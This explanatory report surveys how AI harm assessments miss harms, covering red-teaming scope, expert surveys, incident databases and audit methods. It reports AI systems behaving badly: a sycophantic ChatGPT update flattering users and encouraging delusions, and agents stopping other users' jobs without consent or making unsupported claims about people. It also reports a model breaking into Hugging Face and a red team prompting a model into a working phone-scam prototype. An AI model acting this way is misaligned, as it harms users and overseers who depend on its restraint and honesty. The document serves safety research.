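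Open-ended instructions don't guarantee a wide search. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from three red-teaming exercises and conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behavior, and sorted them all by subject. About 30% of the users' conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the red teamers'. In an earlier Anthropic exercise with open-ended instructions, many testers asked for help with crimes and other malicious acts. At DEF CON, a hacker conference, many tried to extract passwords and personal data.

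People with considerable freedom in how they attacked a model rarely tried what ordinary users complained about most. That gap is not a count of missed harms, since a user may flag a reply merely because it is useless. The exercises also differed in who took part, so instructions can't explain everything.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their definition of harm from an earlier dataset or automated judge. Some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, while others count only replies that could plausibly cause harm. When the researchers applied different judges to the same replies, the choice of judge could change their conclusions about how models compared. Sociologists who used an engineer's automated judge might therefore report much the same results as the engineer.

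A small change to the rating form can bring out more concerns from the same raters. The form in the image experiment named three kinds of harm: bias, sexual content and violence. It also had an optional comment box, where raters left 5,372 comments. They mentioned fear 233 times, sometimes about images they had marked as not harmful. Distorted faces disturbed them, and some objected to an offensive prompt even when the image it produced was innocuous. Some of these comments are complaints about quality, and a third of the raters left no comments. But the comment box widened the list of concerns, which the group comparisons had not done.

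### Experts, the public and affected groups

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) summarises a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. The experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, particularly about medical care, the economy and education. However, people who disagree about whether AI will improve medicine can still have the same harms in mind.

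Moreira and Constantinides (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared the fears of members of the American public with those of 100 people whom Time magazine had named as influential in AI. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the influential people emphasised regulation. Adding lay people to an assessment would therefore not necessarily shift its focus from catastrophes to everyday harms. They also found that women and people of colour on Time's list often held different views from their counterparts in the general public, so a company that recruits a more diverse group of AI experts may still miss what the public thinks.

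There is some evidence that lay people can add to experts' lists of AI harms. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) reports that earlier research by Mun and colleagues found that lay people who considered specific uses of AI could imagine a diverse set of harms, which complemented those defined by experts. This finding does not show whether those harms are real or serious.

Lay people may also leave out harms they have experienced. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) notes that the public may lack the vocabulary and knowledge to report them. A man who sleeps badly after months of late-night chatbot conversations may never think of this as an AI harm, though a clinician might ask about it.

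### What the MIT panel ranked highly

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The worst level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These five risks had the highest average severity if nobody adds new safeguards:

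| Risk | Panel members with expertise in it | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order within the table means little, because only 0.05 points separate the highest score from the lowest. The panel supports the companies' decision to list weapons and cyberattacks, but it also rates concentration of power highly, a risk that company frameworks and most policy documents neglect.

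How the researchers recruited the panel probably affected these figures. They invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other panel members presumably nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts. If their extra worry is the same for every risk, the percentages are too high but the ranking is still right.

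The experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, which further weakens the ranking. Someone who has spent years studying the concentration of power may have chosen the subject because it seemed so dangerous. Only 34 panel members claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. The environmental specialists put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% even with cost-effective safeguards, which made environmental harm one of only five risks above 10% in that scenario. Specialists in other subjects might have given a much lower figure or a higher one.

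The wording of the survey mattered as well. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth out of 24, but it ranked twentieth by severity. This may be because the severity scale described ten kinds of damage, from deaths to loss of privacy, but not psychological harm, so experts had no obvious way to record a concern that chatbots would leave millions of people lonelier.

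The same scale had no way to record harm to AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main results and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant. The panel included 111 people who knew about overreliance and 48 who knew about AI welfare, but the form made it hard for them to express what they knew.

### Who can act on a concern

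The same people can produce different findings under different voting rules, because a concern changes an assessment only if the rules give it some weight. If five people rate a chatbot's reply and only one recognises a coded insult, a majority vote will pass the reply as safe, however carefully the tester recruited the five. Weidinger and colleagues mostly gave such decisions to members of the targeted group. When two annotators disagreed strongly, a third read both explanations before giving a verdict.

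The people most exposed to a harm often have the least power over the assessment. The MIT panel judged AI users and others affected by AI to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers and governments. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks themselves. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research on projects that consulted users or campaigners without giving them any say in the decisions. The British farmworkers in the 2,4,5-T dispute were in a similar position.

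Companies can also give their staff checklists and impact assessments to help them anticipate harm. De Miguel Velazquez cites a review that found researchers often evaluate whether such tools are easy to use rather than whether they achieve their purpose. An engineer might find a checklist easy to use and tick "emotional dependence", but still release the model that day without changing it.

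## AI harms that appeared outside the tested settings

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, although staff had discussed the danger that ChatGPT would flatter its users and some testers had sensed a problem with the new version. Within days, users reported that it had praised absurd ideas and encouraged delusions.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

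OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding replies that do well on several measures. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

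| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI reports no problem |

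The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured approval, which flattery tends to win. Training for the update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly favored the behavior the model had just learned.

The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the sycophancy, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The test results were good, though a few testers were uneasy, and OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

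By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

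Nobody knows how many users the update harmed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects individual reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. It also describes delusions and a death linked to ChatGPT, but does not establish that the update caused them.

### Omission, exclusion or failure to act

Sycophancy is best described as a known risk that OpenAI failed to act on. It was not an omission, because OpenAI's staff had discussed it "for a while" and the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. Nor was it clearly an exclusion, since OpenAI describes no decision to leave it out of the tests. OpenAI failed first by not making sycophancy part of its release tests, and again by overruling the testers who sensed that something was wrong.

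The difficulty of measuring sycophancy is a weak excuse. Georgetown Law points to public datasets for testing it and to research on it that Anthropic published in 2023. Commercial incentives could explain more, because the update pleased users, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that anyone ignored the problem for commercial reasons.

The episode partly supports the argument about framing. The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, not on people whom ChatGPT's flattery might lead to leave a job. But the expert testers were experienced model designers, and some of them noticed the problem anyway. A psychologist might have helped them identify what bothered them, but that would not have helped if the company had still trusted its numbers more than the testers' concerns.

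This information comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. Georgetown Law notes that the company had neither said who approved the release nor let outsiders verify its fixes.

### How emotional reliance became a standard test

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy to its release tests. It also promised to treat personality problems, deception and similar issues as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment. It said one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. The list of harms had become outdated because people's use of the product had changed.

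OpenAI introduced the new tests in stages. In August 2025, its system card for GPT-5 included a sycophancy test on which GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). On 27 October, the company said it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month.

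In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. That is a large improvement in the model's responses, but it does not show how users are doing after six months.

The tests also depend on which users the testers imagine. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that companies evaluate AI for a typical adult and then release it to everyone. In December 2021, for example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult would probably have recognised the danger, so the same reply is riskier for a child. The paper cites a survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions.

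Their explanation works well for children and for older people whose judgment is declining. It works less well for some of their other cases. The finance employee who transferred $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues, for example, was the kind of adult they say companies already have in mind.

### Testing a team of agents

A test can also miss a harm because it examines one AI agent when customers will use several. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

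In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

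With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern reversed in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. A developer could not have predicted either task's gap from the single agent's results or from the other task's gap.

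Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Each programmer on a team worked on one part of the program. Teams tested the whole program on real data less often than the single agent did, so they noticed less often that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

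That result may overstate the effect. The language model that recorded the agents' behavior from their transcripts already had access to the number of patients each program had missed. The researchers told it to rely only on quotations from the transcripts, but the outcomes could still have influenced what it recorded. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less clearly in the news task.

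Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

### Agents that serve different people

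The nine agents all worked for the same customer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different user, and the users' requests competed for something they shared. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

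| What the users shared | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of the work finished, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

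In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. As the group sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run without the consent of those users' agents. Opus 5 never did this. In more than half of the group bookings arranged by Claude teams, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person.

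Separate agents don't always do worse than a coordinator. When each patient gave the clinic all the relevant facts in one call, teams running GPT-5.6-terra scored 89.6%, compared with 89.9% for the coordinator. Better instructions also raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95.3%, well above the original coordinator. However, the researchers designed every scenario so that requests would conflict, and they did not check the language model's judgments about consent and unsupported claims against human judgments. The results therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

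Groups of agents have already caused some harm outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues cite a public wiki that a swarm of agents hijacked in 2026. Testing one agent at a time could miss both that behaviour and the less noticeable failure in which sixteen agents each wait for another to act.

### Cyberattack, a harm that companies listed early

By contrast, the list worked fairly well for cyberattacks. OpenAI has tracked this risk since the first version of its framework in 2023, and it was already checking its most advanced models for the ability to help with cyberattacks at the time of the sycophancy episode. Williams and Scurrell report that CrowdStrike, a security company, later found that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in one year. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported another marked rise since September.

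Listing the harm early gave developers time to build tests, set thresholds and prepare safeguards. OpenAI could recognise Astra as its first "critical" model because it had already defined the term and had ways to test for it. The attacks still increased, partly because a company's list covers only its own models and attackers can use someone else's. Nobody knows how many more attacks there would have been without the early work.

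Even a listed harm can appear outside the tested setting, as when an OpenAI model that the company was not monitoring broke into Hugging Face. Cyberattacks are also unusually easy to list, because security specialists had studied them for decades before anyone used AI to carry them out. The fact that companies listed them is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would notice a harm that builds up over months, or one that only a clinician would recognise.

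### Comparing incidents with tests

These cases show that tests can miss harms, but someone choosing what to test also needs to know which gaps are largest. De Miguel Velazquez's comparison suggests that the largest gap is in interactions between people and AI, which account for 69% of recorded harms but fewer than 10% of evaluations.

The second figure comes from the survey of evaluations by Weidinger and colleagues. A chart in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) gives the exact shares: 85.6% of evaluations examined what a system can do, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% effects on society. De Miguel Velazquez dates the figure to 2024, but the survey stopped in October 2023. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports a more systematic search, which covered more than 200 evaluations up to December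 2023 and again found few that studied human interaction. Neither survey includes the tests of emotional reliance that OpenAI introduced in 2025.

The 69% comes from *Decoding Real-World AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velazquez and three colleagues, 2024). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure. It sorted incidents into the three groups that Weidinger and colleagues had used for evaluations. Of 1,894 incidents, 472 (25%) arose in human interaction, 58% came from what the system did on its own, and 17% came from wider effects on society. Daniele Quercia is an author of both incident studies, so the difference is unlikely to come from rival research groups.

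The samples may explain part of the difference. Allmendinger and colleagues included only incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their sample therefore included Tesla's cars and Google's search engine but excluded OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Google's owner, Alphabet. Classification also depends partly on judgment. One researcher could classify a crash as a fault in the driving software, and another as a driver trusting the software too much.

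With the newer figure, human interaction's share of incidents is nearly three times its share of evaluations, rather than more than seven times. The share of incidents is still larger, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which incidents researchers count.

The two shares don't have to match, so a gap between them doesn't prove neglect. Evidence on whether good test results are followed by fewer harms would be better, but it is largely missing. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, nobody had checked the results of the 40 benchmarks it covers against real incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in some of more than 300,000 real interactions.

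### What incident counts leave out

Most incident records begin with a news story. The monitor described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* finds incidents through a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Such records miss harms that no journalist hears about, and are unlikely to include a user who slowly loses touch with friends. Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries.

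Databases also define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that inconsistent definitions and categories make incidents hard to compare. Totals differ as a result. Stanford University's AI Index, which Williams and Scurrell cite, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents since 2016, including 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

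Rising incident totals do not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. The AI Index figure for 2025 is about 2.4 times the figure for 2023, but if people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, incidents per use would have fallen. Totals may also rise because journalists become more interested in a subject. TIME reports that incidents involving human interaction, including "ChatGPT psychosis", rose in 2025 while reports of discrimination fell, and some of that change could reflect what newspapers chose to cover.

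Incident counts also reveal little about severity. Allmendinger and colleagues count each harmful event or continuing episode once, so a misleading picture in search results counts the same as a fatal crash. By this rule, the GPT-4o update would be a single incident, however many people it affected.

A company that divided its testing budget according to past incidents would spend nothing on harms that have never happened, such as an AI-designed pandemic. Incident data can reveal that a list of risks omits a harm people already suffer, but a lack of incidents isn't enough to justify removing a harm from the list.

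### How many incidents fell under a harm already being tested

No study has measured what share of known AI incidents involved a harm the developer was already testing for. To measure this, researchers would have to back-test, matching each incident with the tests in use at the time. The closest evidence concerns the risks companies disclosed.

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors about their main risks in SEC filings. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted AI incidents and the AI risks in these filings into the 24 types used by the MIT AI Risk Repository, then compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies had disclosed. In 45% of cases, a company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. In 50%, the company disclosed it neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

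Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to the news media. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which fell under a risk Alphabet had disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a harm that Alphabet's disclosed risks did not cover.

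These figures don't measure the share of harms that companies tested for. A company may test for a risk without telling investors, or mention a risk it never tests. Filings are also about risks to the company, so they can omit a harm that costs it nothing, even if its engineers know about it. Half is a generous estimate of coverage because one general sentence about AI errors can count as disclosure of many different incidents.

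The share of incidents counted as undisclosed also depends on how broad the categories are. It fell from 50% to 42% when Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the 24 types with seven broad ones, and to 26% when they accepted a disclosure of any AI harm. The breadth of the categories would also affect the results of a study of tests.

A different comparison, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), used the risks that developers described in 64,116 model cards, the documents that accompany published models. Allmendinger and colleagues report that, in this comparison, both developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. TIME reports that incidents of malicious AI use, particularly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, faster than any other kind of incident. Model cards come from thousands of small developers as well as the largest companies, so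 this gap in attention may be narrower at a company such as OpenAI.

Companies seldom added a missing risk to their filings after an incident. Of the 1,049 incidents whose type of risk had not been disclosed beforehand, there were only 99 (9%) after which the company disclosed the risk in its next filing or reported the incident itself. Nearly two-thirds of those 99 incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were expanding their lists of AI risks anyway, so the incidents may not have prompted the disclosures. OpenAI began adding sycophancy to its release tests within a week of withdrawing the update, but that failure was public, embarrassing and easy to trace to a single release.

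## How an evaluation programme can audit its own scope

OpenAI began testing new models for sycophancy only after a flattering version of ChatGPT had reached the public. A scope audit is meant to find such gaps sooner. The auditor checks whether the assessors looked for the right harms, which is separate from how well they measured the ones they looked for.

An evaluation programme can audit its scope in six ways, and a small programme might start with two or three. Whichever it chooses, participants should list the harms they can think of before they see the existing list, because a short list can mislead readers, as it did in the fault-tree experiments.

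### A public register of exclusions

The easiest procedure is to publish a list of what the programme has decided not to examine. The head of testing keeps a table of every harm category the team considered and set aside, with the reason, the evidence for it, a named owner, a review date, and an event that would trigger an earlier review. For example, a company that sells a coding agent might exclude harm from several agents working together because each customer can run only one. The team would review that entry in six months, or as soon as the company lets customers run a second agent.

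A useful reason for excluding a harm is specific enough to be proved wrong. A team can tell when "each customer can run only one agent" stops being true, but it can't test "low priority". The register should also distinguish harms the team thinks are small from those it can't measure, can't afford to study or expects someone else to handle. Otherwise, readers may assume that every excluded harm poses little danger.

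Stelling and colleagues found that even OpenAI and Meta, which publish criteria for including a risk, do not explain why the categories they exclude do not meet those criteria.

There is little direct evidence that registers improve assessments. The historical cases only weakly suggest that they do. The public Reactor Safety Study drew scrutiny much sooner than the secret nuclear war plans, but the two differed in many other ways.

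A register can't contain a harm that nobody thought of. It can also go out of date as people miss reviews and the owners of entries change jobs. Company lawyers may object to a signed record showing that the company knew about a harm and chose not to test for it, and staff may then write vaguer entries. A regulator could weaken the incentive to be vague by requiring a register from every developer, so that honest developers don't look worse than the rest.

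### Separate lists from different disciplines

In the second procedure, an organiser recruits teams with different training, such as security engineers, clinicians and consumer advisers. Each team gets the same description of the product, its users and the period to consider, but not the company's list or the other teams' ideas. For each harm, the team writes a sentence on who gets hurt and how. Someone outside the teams then merges the lists, following matching rules written in advance. The teams meet only after the lists are merged, to discuss the differences and add anything new.

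This produces a merged list that records who thought of each category. If only the clinicians listed emotional dependence, the company learns that the product may cause it and that its engineers didn't think of it.

Research on software inspection, in which people read a document to find its defects, supports working separately first. Briand, El Emam and colleagues cite studies in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* suggesting that people find most defects while reading alone and that meetings add rather little. This isn't evidence for mixing disciplines, which neither the ammonia study nor the experiments on AI assessors tested.

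Teams can also appear independent when they are not. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one red teamer who had reused a dataset with 14 ready-made harm categories, and another who had inherited a definition of toxicity from an automated classifier. If the engineers and the clinicians both begin with the same published catalogue of AI risks, their lists will agree because of the catalogue. The organiser should therefore ask each team to work from memory and experience first, and to declare any list it consults later.

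### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many categories neither team found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some deer. If half the deer they catch on a second day have marks, they probably marked about half the population on the first day.

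Suppose that there are *N* harm categories in all. The first team lists *a* of them, the second lists *b*, and *m* categories appear on both lists. If the first team's choices have no bearing on the second team's, the second team should find the same share of the first team's categories as it finds of all categories:

*m* / *a* = *b* / *N*, and therefore *N* = *ab* / *m*.

Together, the teams have found *a* + *b* − *m* categories. Subtracting this from the estimated total gives an estimate of the number that both missed. The table shows two invented cases.

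| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First team's list (*a*) | 20 | 20 |
| Second team's list (*b*) | 15 | 15 |
| On both lists (*m*) | 12 | 6 |
| Estimated total (*ab* / *m*) | 25 | 50 |
| Found by at least one team | 23 | 29 |
| Estimated number missed | 2 | 21 |

The teams with little overlap found more categories in total, but the estimate suggests they also missed many more. When two searches turn up mostly different things, there is probably a lot left to find.

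When the overlap is small, a single matching decision can change the estimate a lot. If the person merging the lists decides that one of the six shared categories is two different harms, the overlap falls to five, the estimated total rises to 60 and the number missed rises to 30. One extra match would reduce the number missed to about 15. A standard correction, the Chapman estimate, is (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 47 instead of 50. It can still be calculated when the lists share nothing, but the result is then not very reliable.

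### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

The estimate tends to be too low when the teams have similar training. Suppose 40 categories exist but engineers can recognise only 20. Two engineering teams each list ten of those 20, and five appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, so the teams conclude that they have missed five categories when they have missed 25.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, explain why better arithmetic can't account for items that neither search could ever find. The method estimates how many items at least one search could have found, and the overlap between the searches contains no information about the rest.

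Specialists with complementary expertise can have the opposite effect. Suppose that 20 of the 40 categories are technical and 20 concern people's daily lives. Security engineers list 15 of the technical ones and four of the others, while clinicians list four technical ones and 15 of the others. If the lists overlap only by chance within each type, they would share about three categories of each. Each list has 19 entries, about six of them shared, so the formula gives about 60 categories, 20 too many.

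In this case the auditor can correct the error by estimating each type separately. The estimate for technical harms is 15 × 4 / 3 = 20, and the estimate for the other type is also 20. Takamatsu and colleagues recommend the same approach for their own subject, because their search method found some types far more easily than others. But an auditor has to know which types matter before dividing the lists.

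The teams must also define categories in the same way. If one team writes "emotional dependence" and the other writes "excessive attachment", someone merging the lists carelessly will count them as two harms. In the invented case with 12 shared categories, failing to match three of them would raise the estimated total from 25 to 33. Treating two different harms as one lowers it. The organiser can reduce both errors by fixing the level of detail in advance, perhaps by asking for categories about as broad as "phishing" instead of "cyber".

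Entries that aren't real harms inflate the total too. Takamatsu and colleagues measured a similar effect after volunteers began tidying a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. They compared a simple text search with a complete index of which parts of the proof used which others. About 18% of the search's matches across files were false, and the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. The usual 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, well above the true number of 74,660. A narrow interval is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if the method's assumptions are wrong.

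### What software inspectors learned

Software engineers have used capture-recapture in several forms. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and seeing how many the testers found. Others later compared the defects that two testers found independently. In 1992, Eick and colleagues extended the method to inspections of design documents. They did not know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

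Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the estimate on requirements documents whose true number of defects was known. One document, for a cash machine, had 29. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected the documents in experiments in 1994 and 1995. Briand and colleagues took the defects each inspector had found, formed every possible group of two or more inspectors, and compared each group's estimates with the true number.

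The estimates were usually too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best estimation methods allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their typical error was between 5% and 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimation and proposes adjusting the estimates based on experience.

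Capture-recapture is harder to apply to harm categories than to defects in a document. A document stays the same while people inspect it, but an AI product may acquire new users and new harms within a month. People also agree more readily on what counts as one defect than on what counts as one category of harm. Even for software, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) concluded in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that researchers had mostly evaluated the method and needed more experience of applying it.

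An evaluation programme should use four or more teams if it can afford them. A small overlap between their results is a good reason to keep looking, while a large one is reassuring only if the teams had different training and sources.

### Open-ended red teaming

In open-ended red teaming, testers look for harms that nobody has listed, rather than trying to make a model produce a known harm as they would in standard red teaming. The organiser gives them the finished product and some realistic situations, but no list of harms. Testers should include people who know those situations, such as nurses for a medical chatbot, and should sometimes act as ordinary users rather than attackers. They write down anything that worries them, even if they can't name it. Someone else groups the notes, and any group that fits no existing category becomes a candidate for the programme's list of harms.

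In the last step, which is easy to forget, a named person must accept or reject each candidate by a deadline and record the reasons in the register. Without this rule, a tester's concern can appear in a report and change nothing. Stelling and colleagues found no company that clearly committed to using red-team findings to update its risk models.

Microsoft's red team does this work at scale, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team helps define new harm categories and then builds ways to measure them. The paper recommends starting with a possible effect on people and working back to how the system could cause it.

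In one operation, the testers wondered how a more persuasive language model could help a criminal. They wrote a prompt that got the model to accept the task of scamming someone, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to make a working prototype of an automated telephone scammer. Testing only the model's written replies would not have revealed how easily someone could assemble the whole system.

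This is a company's account of its own work, and it does not state how many new categories the team found or how many later proved important. It shows that a team can do such work, but not how useful the work is for the time it takes.

Open-ended exercises can become narrow unintentionally. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own subcategories. They conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that organisers never asked testers to look for. They want organisers to publish the instructions along with the results.

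Their simulations also suggest that the wording of instructions matters. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the original instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. These features came from five real sets of instructions, so something else about those instructions could explain the differences. Success rates also measure how often an attacker produces a known kind of harm, so an organiser who wants to find new categories might do better with fewer examples, even if the testers' measured success rate falls.

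Requiring testers to find new attacks doesn't ensure that they look for new kinds of harm. One participant in *Organization Matters* described a red team that had to invent new strategies rather than reuse old ones. A tester can do that by finding a tenth way to extract a password, which is a harm the team already tests for. The same study found that developers often strengthen a system in advance against the categories they know testers will use. Good results in those categories may then be poor evidence about harms outside them.

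### Sorting real conversations without preset categories

Companies can also study how people use their products to look for harms their assessments missed. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study use of its Claude models, which doesn't require anyone to choose categories beforehand. A language model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software converts these descriptions into numbers and groups similar ones. Another model names each group, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that someone can start with "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

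In a scope audit, an analyst and an outside reviewer ask what could go wrong for the people in each group of users, then check whether that harm is on the company's list. The list might have no category for the harms facing a large group of users who ask whether they should leave their partners.

The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Clio can group conversations, but a reviewer may still not recognise the harm in a group. The best reason for optimism is the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues, in which users often complained about advice, a subject red teamers almost ignored.

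Rare harms can disappear when Clio sorts conversations into groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, explains that Clio protects privacy by removing small groups, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations. If 30 people in a million conversations describe the same delusion, the analyst may never see it. Slow harms can disappear too, because a lonely user's conversations about recipes, work and insomnia may end up in three different groups. To find that user, the company would have to follow people over time with their consent, which creates a larger privacy risk.

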